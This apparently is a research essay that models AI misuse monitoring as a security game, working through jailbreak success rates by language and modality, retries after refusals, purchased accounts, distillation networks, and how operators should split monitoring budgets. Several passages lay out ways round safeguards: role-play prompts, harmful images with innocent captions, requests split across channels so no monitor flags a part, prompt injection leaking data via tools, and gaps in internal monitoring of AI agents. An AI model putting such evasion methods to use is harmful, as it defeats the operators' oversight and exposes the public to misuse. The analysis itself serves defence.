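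The researchers sent every version to four models between October 2025 and January 2026. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), which produced 52,272 ratings. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

Overall, 26.0% of text attacks and 24.4% of attacks with images succeeded. The differences between models and between languages were larger. The table gives the success rates, with English results for each model's predecessor on the same scenarios.

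| Model | English: text / image | Spanish: text / image | Predecessor, English: text / image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% / 10.9% | 12.3% / 10.5% | 14.3% / 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% / 18.6% | 10.5% / 12.0% | 30.1% / 8.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% / 45.5% | 33.3% / 30.7% | 63.6% / 61.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% / 31.9% | 36.4% / 34.8% | 31.9% / 45.4% |

In both English and Spanish, text was the weaker channel for Claude and Pixtral, while images were weaker for GPT-5. Qwen was weaker on images in English and on text in Spanish. Many of these gaps are too small to matter. In English, the statistical analysis found a credible difference between text and images only for Pixtral.

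Language had a larger effect. The most vulnerable model was Pixtral in English and Qwen in Spanish. Role-play was much less effective in Spanish, while harmful images with innocent captions were more effective. Different people rated the two languages, so differences between the raters may explain some of this. But if the Spanish-language raters had only been more lenient, the rates for all four models should have fallen, and Qwen's rose. An operator whose users write in several languages may therefore need to treat each combination of language and modality as a separate channel.

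OpenAI's models changed the most between generations. GPT-4o was far weaker on text than on images (30.1% against 8.4%), while GPT-5 was about equally weak on both. If channel values were proportional to these rates, the best split of a budget of 1 would have been 78% on text and 22% on images for GPT-4o, and 49% and 51% for GPT-5. An operator that switched models but kept the old split would have let attackers gain 60% more through images than under the new best split.

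Ford and colleagues conclude that success rates fell in three of the four model families, but they compare an average over both languages for the new models with an English-only figure for the old ones. In English alone, OpenAI's rate fell only from 19.2% to 18.1%, because the improvement on text almost exactly offset the deterioration on images. An operator that tracked only the average would have missed both changes.

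The image results are also weaker evidence about images than they seem, because in 211 of the 363 scenarios the harmful request was in the text and the image was harmless. A monitor that read only images would have found nothing wrong in those scenarios.

### Audio and video

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also tested video and spoken audio. It converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms and tried them on eleven models, four from Google's Gemini family and the rest open. Five language models decided by majority vote whether each answer was harmful, and their decisions matched the consensus of human raters 90% of the time.

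The weakest form of input varied from model to model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was text plus speech with background noise, which drew harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with an average of 6% for text, images, video or audio alone. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model, it was an image containing written words, at 73%. Only one of the eleven models did worst on a form that included video. Many of the others did worst on an image combined with speech.

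Pan and colleagues then gave MiniCPM-o extra safety training and compared its weaknesses before and after:

| Safety training for MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Harmful answers: text | Words in an image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% |
| Text examples (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% |
| Image and text examples (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% |

Training on text helped on the other channels, but it left images seven times as weak as text. Training on images and text reduced all three rates, and speech replaced images as the weakest channel. An operator that adds safety training therefore has to retest every channel, including those the training was not meant to change.

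These rates exclude requests that the model did not understand. That makes sense for testing safety training, because failing to understand a request doesn't show that the model would refuse it. But an attacker gains nothing from a misunderstood request. If a model understood only half of noisy recordings (an invented figure), a rate of 51% would mean harmful answers to about a quarter of them. An update that improved the model's speech recognition could then double that share without changing its benchmark score.

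### From success rates to channel values

A channel's value depends on what the attacker can do with a successful answer as well as on how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a fraudster wants a false bank statement. Text attacks succeed 20% of the time but produce only a description of a convincing statement, worth 5. Image attacks succeed 10% of the time and produce an altered copy of a real one, worth 40. (These figures are invented.)

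value of text = 0.2 × 5 = 1

value of images = 0.1 × 40 = 4

An operator that used the success rates as values would put two-thirds of a budget of 1 on text, leaving the attacker a return of 2.67 on images. With the correct values, it would put 80% of the budget on images and reduce the return to 0.8.

Ford and colleagues' definition of success makes this kind of error likely, because a mildly harmful answer counts as much as one that could cause severe and irreversible damage. They also analysed the harm ratings themselves and found that answers to text attacks tended to be more harmful for Claude and Pixtral but less harmful for GPT-5. But a harm rating doesn't measure how much an answer helped the attacker. Instructions that anyone can find in a library may look very harmful and make almost no difference.

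When Anthropic investigates misuse, it tries to measure uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of the operation. Uplift is closer than a success rate to the quantity used in the game, but investigators can only estimate it for attackers they have caught.

An attack that takes a week to prepare is worth less to the attacker than one that takes a minute, even if both succeed equally often. The attacker spends this effort whether or not the operator inspects the attack, so the operator should subtract it from the attacker's expected return after adjusting that return for coverage.

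Like a classifier's average miss rate, an average success rate doesn't show how well the best attacks work. In Ford and colleagues' tests, the odds of success were about seven times as high for role-play attacks as for attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions. The operator should therefore base a channel's value on the best attacks testers can find there.

An operator that relies on outside tests can also count the same protection twice. A channel's value to an attacker assumes that nobody stops the attack, but outside researchers test models through the developer's interface and can't see what moderation runs behind it. If a classifier blocks most image attacks during a test, images will look nearly worthless to an attacker. An operator that then moved monitoring capacity away from images would remove the protection that produced the low score. The operator can avoid this by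 running the tests itself with its monitors off.

### Allocating with a range of values

Even after this testing, an operator may know only that audio is worth between 4 and 9. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) points out that an algorithm can only be as good as the game it receives, and mentions two ways to deal with unknown payoffs. One assumes that each payoff lies within a known interval. The other, called Bayesian, assigns probabilities to the possible games.

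When channel values are known only as intervals, a cautious operator minimizes the attacker's largest possible gain over those intervals. In the zero-sum game, this means solving the allocation as usual with every channel's value at the top of its interval. If only audio is uncertain, the operator plans as though its value were 9, and w cannot exceed 5.95.

This guarantee leaves the operator much worse off than it could have been if audio turns out to be worth 4. The operator could instead minimize its largest regret, where regret is the gap between the w it gets and the w it could have had if it had known the true value.

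| Allocation, B = 1 | Coverage: text / image / audio | w if audio is worth 4 | w if audio is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 4 | 0.556 / 0.444 / 0 | 4.44 | 9 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.455 / 0.318 / 0.227 | 5.45 | 6.96 |
| Plan for 9 | 0.405 / 0.256 / 0.339 | 5.95 | 5.95 |

With the middle allocation, the operator is at most 1.01 above the best it could have done. The largest gap is 3.05 if it plans for 4 and 1.51 if it plans for 9.

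A Bayesian operator who believes audio is worth either 4 or 9 would minimize average loss by planning for 9 if the chance of 9 exceeds about 33%, and by leaving audio uncovered if the chance is lower. At even odds, planning for the average value of 6.5 leads to an average loss of 6.29, compared with 5.95 from planning for 9, because the attacker presumably knows what audio is worth and will exploit it when the value is high.

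### Learning from attacks

An operator that faces many attacks can also learn the relative value of two channels by changing its coverage and watching when attackers switch, provided they can see the coverage. Suppose text is worth 10 to attackers, images are worth 8 and nothing is monitored, so they use text. As the operator raises coverage on text, they switch to images when it passes 0.2, which shows that images are worth 80% as much as text. The operator could find this switching point to within 0.01 in seven trials by halving the range of possible values each time.

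*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* applies this principle to whole games. Its algorithm starts with no information about the attacker's payoffs and learns them from how the attacker responds to different random deployments. The number of trials it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. An AI operator would have trouble using it, because misusers can't see the coverage and may not react to a change for weeks. The operator would also have to deliberately lower its protection on some channels.

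Balcan, Blum and colleagues, in *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015), take a different approach in which the defender faces a sequence of attackers and adjusts its random policy as it goes. Researchers judge such methods by regret, which in this setting means

regret after T attacks = defender's total loss − total loss under the best fixed policy in hindsight

If the average regret per attack shrinks towards zero, the defender eventually does about as well as if it had known from the start which attackers were coming. With n targets, k known types of attacker and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Balcan and colleagues' method has an average regret of at most a constant times

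√(n² × k × log(nk) / T)

*Learning in Auctions* (2015) improves this to 2√(k/T), which does not depend on the number of targets. The method works roughly as follows.

1. Record the type of each past attacker.

2. Add a random number of imaginary attackers of each type to the record.

3. Calculate the best allocation against the combined record and use it for the next attack.

4. Add the new attacker to the record and repeat.

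The imaginary attackers keep the allocation from depending too closely on the latest events, which an opponent could otherwise exploit.

With two types of attacker, 2√(k/T) falls to 0.05 after 3,200 attacks, which is an average excess loss of 0.5 per attack on the three-channel scale, where the highest value is 10. An operator that sees 100 fraud attempts a day would reach 3,200 in about a month. An operator that sees one serious attempt to build a weapon each month would need 267 years. Halving the regret would take four times as many attacks. For a closely related kind of game, *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) cites a proof that no method can make total regret grow more slowly than √T. Its own method achieves that rate with several attackers at once and attack levels that change over time.

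These bounds assume that the defender has a list of possible attackers and knows what each of them wants. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and proves that if the defender sees only what each attacker did, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will shrink to zero. If the defender also learns the attacker's type after each round, an algorithm can again keep total regret to roughly √T growth. An AI operator therefore has to investigate some attacks, as well as count them by channel, to find out what the attackers wanted and how much they valued the answers.

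A patient attacker can also mislead the defender. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study opponents who accept a worse result now to get a better one later. Suppose an organised group sends all its attacks as images until the operator believes images are worth 16 instead of 8. The operator moves coverage to images, and an attack on text then returns 6.15 instead of 4.44. The group gives up at most 1.37 on each image attack and later gains 1.71 on each text attack. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this problem to learning from short-sighted opponents, using methods that tolerate some misleading responses.

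Even accurate data may cover too little. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier attacker models for assuming that enough data from the first rounds will make them reliable, and for ignoring how attackers adapt after a success or failure. An operator that has always monitored text heavily has no data on what attackers would do if it didn't, and another year of the same policy won't produce any.

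### Attacks that the operator never sees

All these methods need data on attacks, but an operator finds attacks mainly where it inspects. Suppose each of the three channels receives 100 attacks a week, and inspection catches every attack it covers. With coverage of 0.556, 0.444 and 0, the operator finds about 56 attacks on text, 44 on images and none on audio. If it then divides its budget in proportion to these counts, the allocation stays the same, and would do so even if audio received 1,000 attacks a week. Park rangers who use PAWS have the same problem with areas they seldom patrol.

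Dividing the number of finds by the coverage corrects the bias on the monitored channels, since 56/0.556 and 44/0.444 are both about 100. On audio this gives zero divided by zero, so the operator has to inspect at least some audio. With audio coverage of 0.05, the operator would find about five attacks a week, with a chance below 1% of finding none. Five finds give only a rough estimate of the total, but they show that the attacks exist. The other two channels would have 5% less capacity, which would raise w from 4.44 to 4.67.

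Anthropic does something like this when it monitors its own staff's use of Claude for signs of misaligned behaviour. According to thezvi, the company checks a quarter of the exchanges in which its most common coding agents might take a consequential action, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. It excludes steps in which the model uses no tools. thezvi objects to that exclusion, arguing that a monitor should never leave an area completely unmonitored, even if nobody can think what might go wrong there.

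A random 0.02% sample of the raw transcripts, rather than of the classifiers' logs, would have included about 80 of the vendor exchanges each day. If one exchange in 100,000 were an attack, eleven months of these samples would probably have contained no attacks. But the first day's 80 exchanges would have been enough to show that the classifiers were not running.

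## Repeated attempts and attacks spread over several channels

The basic security game assumes that the attacker gets one attempt and uses one channel. An AI system differs most from an airport on these two assumptions, since a bomber caught by airport police does not return the next day. After an AI operator blocks a request, the user can send another one a minute later, or put half of the request in a photograph.

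### Retrying after a refusal

Suppose the operator catches 90% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a blocked attempt has no consequences for the attacker. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. At a detection rate of 99%, the attacker needs 230 attempts for the same 90% chance, and a script can send that many in minutes. In the three-channel example, a text attack against coverage of 0.556 takes 2.25 attempts on average to succeed. The attacker still gets the full value of 10, and monitoring only delays the attack briefly.

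Bans change the sum. Let a be the price of a replacement account, and suppose that every detection closes one. At a 90% detection rate, the attacker uses ten accounts on average to get one success, so the attack pays only if it is worth more than 10a. On a channel with value V and coverage c, the attack pays if

V × (1 − c) > a

Someone deciding whether to make a single attempt would apply the same test. Losing an account doesn't change the odds on the next attempt, so an attacker who finds the first attempt worthwhile will keep trying until one succeeds.

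The same formula gave the budget that sends attackers to another system, so if accounts cost 2, deterring attacks on all three channels takes a budget of 2.05, as it did when the outside option was worth 2. With a budget of 1, the optimal split deters every attack once accounts cost more than 4.44. If accounts cost 2, that budget can at best hold the attacker's profit to 4.76 after paying for accounts. The attack still succeeds eventually, and the operator suffers all the harm. A little more coverage would make the attack more expensive without preventing it.

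Repetition can also work against the attacker when a project needs many answers. Suppose a project takes 30 answers and each request has a 10% chance of detection. If detection gets the person banned, only 4% of attackers finish. If it closes only the account, the attacker can keep opening new ones and will finish after losing an average of 3.3 accounts.

### What an account costs

In June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for a government identity document and sometimes a selfie, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026). By November, sellers were advertising accounts that had apparently passed the check. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found Claude accounts on sale in the names of Indonesian residents, according to Antipov's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026). They cost 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending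 on the subscription, and sellers offered no protection against a later ban. At the lowest price, an attacker facing a 90% detection rate would spend about $500 on accounts for each success. That might deter someone who was only curious, but probably not a fraud gang.

These are asking prices from a single outlet. Antipov also describes a viral post about paying villagers in Sumatra to complete the identity check, and notes that nobody has independently confirmed any resulting sales. Many of the buyers probably have no harmful purpose. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) says that engineers and scholars there prefer it for writing code.

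An attacker may not need an account. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that people in China can usually buy access through intermediaries at about 10% of the official price, despite the identity checks. The size of this trade is uncertain. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* counts six resellers among the roughly 30 tenants of a Beijing office building, but the figure comes from one occupant. IANS repeats a report of tens of thousands of resellers across the country without giving a basis.

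When the operator closes a reseller's account, the reseller can spread the loss over all its customers. If 1,000 customers shared the bill for ten accounts at 350 yuan apiece, each would pay 3.5 yuan. The attacker's own a is then close to zero, but the reseller has a reason to drop a customer who keeps causing bans.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the best evidence of how large account networks can get. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had eventually detected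 and closed every account, the chance of detection per exchange would have been around 0.15%. Most of these requests looked harmless individually, so a request for help with a weapon would presumably be much more likely to be detected.

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The totals include accounts that broke only the rule on supported countries. They also count accounts rather than people, so a single network that replaces each account it loses can add thousands. A rising total could mean better detection, more misuse or cheaper accounts.

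An operator can increase the attacker's loss from each detection by finding linked accounts. If one detection lets the operator close ten accounts, the attacker loses 10a instead of a. Anthropic noticed identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in one of the three campaigns. Another campaign used several types of account, which made the connection harder to see. Blocking new registrations has a similar aim, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia and blocked it from registering new ones. If an operator links accounts by mistake, it may close innocent people's accounts too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 of them, about 11%.

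### When attempts are not independent

The 65% figure for ten attempts depends on each one having a fresh 10% chance. A classifier with a fixed threshold gives the same input the same score every time, so sending it again achieves nothing. Attackers change the wording, but a classifier that recognises one version may recognise most of the others. The same average detection rate of 90% can therefore lead to very different results:

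| Source of the 10% success rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 22 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 10% chance | 10% | 65% | 90% |
| One attacker in five has a method that works half the time | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| One attacker in ten has a method that always works | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An operator that measures only the first attempt can't tell these cases apart. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, but no one can safely extrapolate from that figure to twenty attempts. The success rate would rise to 75% if attempts were independent, but would stay at 50% if half the attackers had a working method and half did not.

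Random inspection is very useful against an attacker who watches for patterns in monitoring, but it is also where retries help the attacker most, because each request has a new chance of going uninspected. The operator can instead select accounts at random and inspect everything a selected account sends for a week. If 90% of accounts are selected, an attacker using one account has a 10% chance of escaping inspection that week, however many requests they send.

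Attackers can also share methods that work. If finding a method takes ten accounts and 1,000 people then use it, each person's share of the search is a hundredth of an account. More generally, if people use a method u times before the operator repairs the weakness, the group gains overall when V is greater than 10a/u. Fast repair keeps u small, so offline monitoring can deter attacks even though it detects each one too late to stop it.

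Sharing also makes the operator's losses less predictable. If 1,000 attackers each have an independent 10% chance of succeeding, about 100 succeed. If they all depend on one method that has a 10% chance of working, either all of them succeed or none do. The average is still 100, but an operator could go a long time without an incident and conclude that its monitoring works.

### What a failed attempt reveals

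*What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) models a defender who assigns security analysts to parts of a network for the day and an attacker who can strike several times before the assignments change. Each analyst independently stops an intrusion with probability 0.5. A failed attack suggests that the targeted part has more analysts than average, so the attacker may do better by attacking a different part next.

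Suppose a defender has three analysts and two equally valuable targets, and tosses a coin once to decide which target gets two analysts and which gets one. Each analyst independently has a 50% chance of stopping an attack on their target. The first attack succeeds 37.5% of the time. If it fails, the chance that the attacked target has two analysts rises from 50% to 60%. A second attack on the same target would then succeed 35% of the time, compared with 40% for an attack on the other target. An attacker who switches after a failure has a 62.5% chance of at least one success in two attempts. If the defender instead used the coin toss to assign all three analysts to one target, a failed first attack would reveal that the other target was unguarded, and a second attack there would always succeed.

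Ling and colleagues mainly wanted to reason in the opposite direction, from defenders' choices to the targets' values. Their learning method recovered those values from simulated defenders' choices alone, which suggests that an operator's staffing plan could reveal which channels it worries about most.

An operator that draws accounts for inspection has to consider the same inference. Suppose it covers 55.6% of accounts on text and 44.4% on images, blocks every attack it inspects, and lets a blocked user carry on. The chance that a user succeeds by trying text and then images depends on how the two draws relate:

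| How the operator selects accounts | Chance that images are inspected after a block on text | Chance that one of the two attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Text or images, never both | 0% | 100% |
| Separate draws for text and images | 44% | 75% |
| The same accounts on both, as far as possible | 80% | 56% |

Each channel has the same coverage in all three rows, so the rows are equally good in the basic model. But an operator facing an attacker who switches channels should watch the same accounts on every channel.

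### Several attacks at once

A group with many accounts can attack several channels at the same time. If the attacks are separate projects whose values add up, the best allocation for the three-channel example changes:

| Channels attacked at once | Best coverage: text / image / audio | Attacker's total expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 / 0.444 / 0 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 12 |

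Putting all monitoring capacity on text was the worst of the four policies against a single attack, because the attacker switched to images. An attacker who uses all three channels regardless of how they are monitored can't respond by switching, so the operator should put its capacity where it prevents the most harm.

McCann and Dahan (2023), in *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, work out a similar case with imperfect sensors. A network has five areas, with 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components that an attacker could hit. The defender has four sensors, which detect 90%, 50%, 40% and 20% of attacks in the area where they are placed, and the attacker attacks ten different components.

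In equilibrium, the attacker hits all three components in the two smallest areas and spreads the other seven attacks over the three large ones. The defender rotates the three best sensors through the large areas, which gives each of those areas an average detection rate of 60%, and leaves the weakest sensor in the area with two components. The smallest area never gets a sensor, because moving the weakest one there would catch 0.2 attacks on average instead of 0.4. On average, 5.4 of the ten attacks go undetected.

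McCann and Dahan prove that the defender can plan for a single attack and still do as well as possible, provided the number of attacks is smaller than the number of areas times the number of components in the smallest area. In this network that means up to four attacks, and the best plan is to rotate all four sensors through all five areas, which gives a detection rate of 40% in each. An input channel has no fixed number of components, but a limit on how many files a user may upload would have a similar effect. A channel with a tight limit needs less monitoring because an attacker can send fewer attacks through it.

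### A request in several parts

The attacks considered so far each use one channel. Suppose each channel has its own monitor, which scores input from 0 to 10 for harmfulness and flags anything above 5. An attacker could split a request that would score 9 across three channels, where each part might score only 3. No monitor would flag its part, but the model would read all three together. In *SoK*, a survey of threats to multimodal models, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) note that individually benign components can interact to produce unsafe behaviour.

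Adding up the scores would catch this request, but it would also flag a harmless session with ten inputs that score 1 each. To tell the two apart, a monitor has to assess what the parts mean together. An operator that built a separate monitor for every combination of channels would soon have too many, since three channels have seven non-empty combinations and ten have 1,023.

The damage from attacking several targets also may not equal the sum of the damage from attacking each one alone. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, give the example of a computer network with 20 nodes, in which destroying either of two particular nodes does damage of 39, but destroying both splits the network and does damage of 238. For another pair, the damage is 75 for either node and 142 for both. A defender who can protect only one pair at a time,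 and who adds up the single values, protects the first pair 34% of the time, when the correct figure is 63%. By the same calculation as for text and images, this mistake raises the attacker's expected gain from 89 to 157.

An AI operator can treat a combination of channels as a channel of its own. Suppose that requests mixing text and images are worth 10 to the attacker and that the separate monitors never catch them. If the operator ignores these requests, w is 10 whatever it does elsewhere. If it inspects mixed sessions as a whole, and covering them takes as much budget as covering text, the best split lowers w to 6.15. With only a tenth as many mixed sessions, w falls to 4.68, close to the original 4.44. In that case the operator would inspect 53% of mixed sessions, using about 5% of its budget.

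When a single success anywhere is enough for the attacker, game theorists speak of a weakest-link game. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, describe the standard version. Both sides divide their resources over n nodes, and the defender holds the system only by matching or exceeding the attacker on every one. If α is n times the attacker's resources divided by the defender's, the defender's chance of holding everything is

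1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if α is greater than 1

For a defender with three times the attacker's resources:

| Nodes to hold | Chance of holding all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 3 (three separate channels) | 50% |
| 7 (all combinations of three channels) | 21% |
| 15 (all combinations of four channels) | 10% |

These percentages show how fast a defence weakens when every combination needs its own protection. They don't predict anything about an AI system, because a misuser doesn't overpower a monitor by committing more resources than the operator. In the strategies that Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn analyse, the defender raises and lowers its effort on all nodes together, because strength on one node is worth little while another is weak. Watching the same accounts on every channel follows the same principle.

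Their own model adds defences that work against more than one kind of attack. Suppose an operator has three units of image review and one of audio review, and the attacker has one unit for each channel. If each reviewer can work on only one channel, the operator holds both channels 37.5% of the time. This rises to 43% if image reviewers can also work on audio at half their usual effectiveness, and to 50% if all reviewers can do either job equally well.

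### Monitoring all the input or the output

A joint-input monitor receives all the model's inputs, so it can detect, before the model answers, a request that is harmful only as a whole. But it has to handle every modality and needs training examples in which only the combination is harmful, which Shieldstral's labelling would not supply. Probes that read a model's activations may need fewer resources, because the model has already combined the inputs by that point.

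An output monitor checks what the model produces, whichever channel the request used. The photographed question, the spoken one and the divided one should all lead to roughly the same instructions for making a toxic agent, so one text classifier on the answer can replace several detectors on the input. But the amount of traffic stays the same, so if each channel has equal traffic, a budget of 1 still covers only a third of the answers. Spreading that budget evenly leaves the attacker a return of 6.67, and the operator has to weight its sample by input channel to bring the return back down to 4.44.

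The most relevant evidence comes from text. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that read the whole exchange seemed more robust than separate classifiers for input and output, though it needed more computing. Reading the question helps a monitor interpret the answer. More generally, Sun and colleagues favour system-level safeguards, such as restrictions on what an AI agent may do, over defences inside the model. They compared 15 defences using their own index, which is weaker evidence than an attack test.

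Output monitoring misses harm that is already complete when the input arrives. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against known images. Claude can't generate images, so a monitor that checked only its answers would have had little chance of detecting these images. After an indirect prompt injection, an assistant may also leak private data through its tools and then give its user an ordinary reply, so the operator has to check tool calls before they take effect. If a model produces speech or images, the operator also has several output channels to monitor.

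With both kinds of monitor, the attacker has to get past two checks. If each catches 90% of attacks independently, only 1% get through, and a success takes 100 accounts on average instead of ten. The second monitor adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first, and a success still takes ten accounts on average.

Neither kind of monitor can recognise a project split between accounts if it examines one session at a time. Anthropic quotes a prompt like those used in the distillation campaigns, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, and so is the answer. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To find a pattern like that, an operator needs records that connect accounts over weeks, and it needs the same records to ban a person instead of an account.
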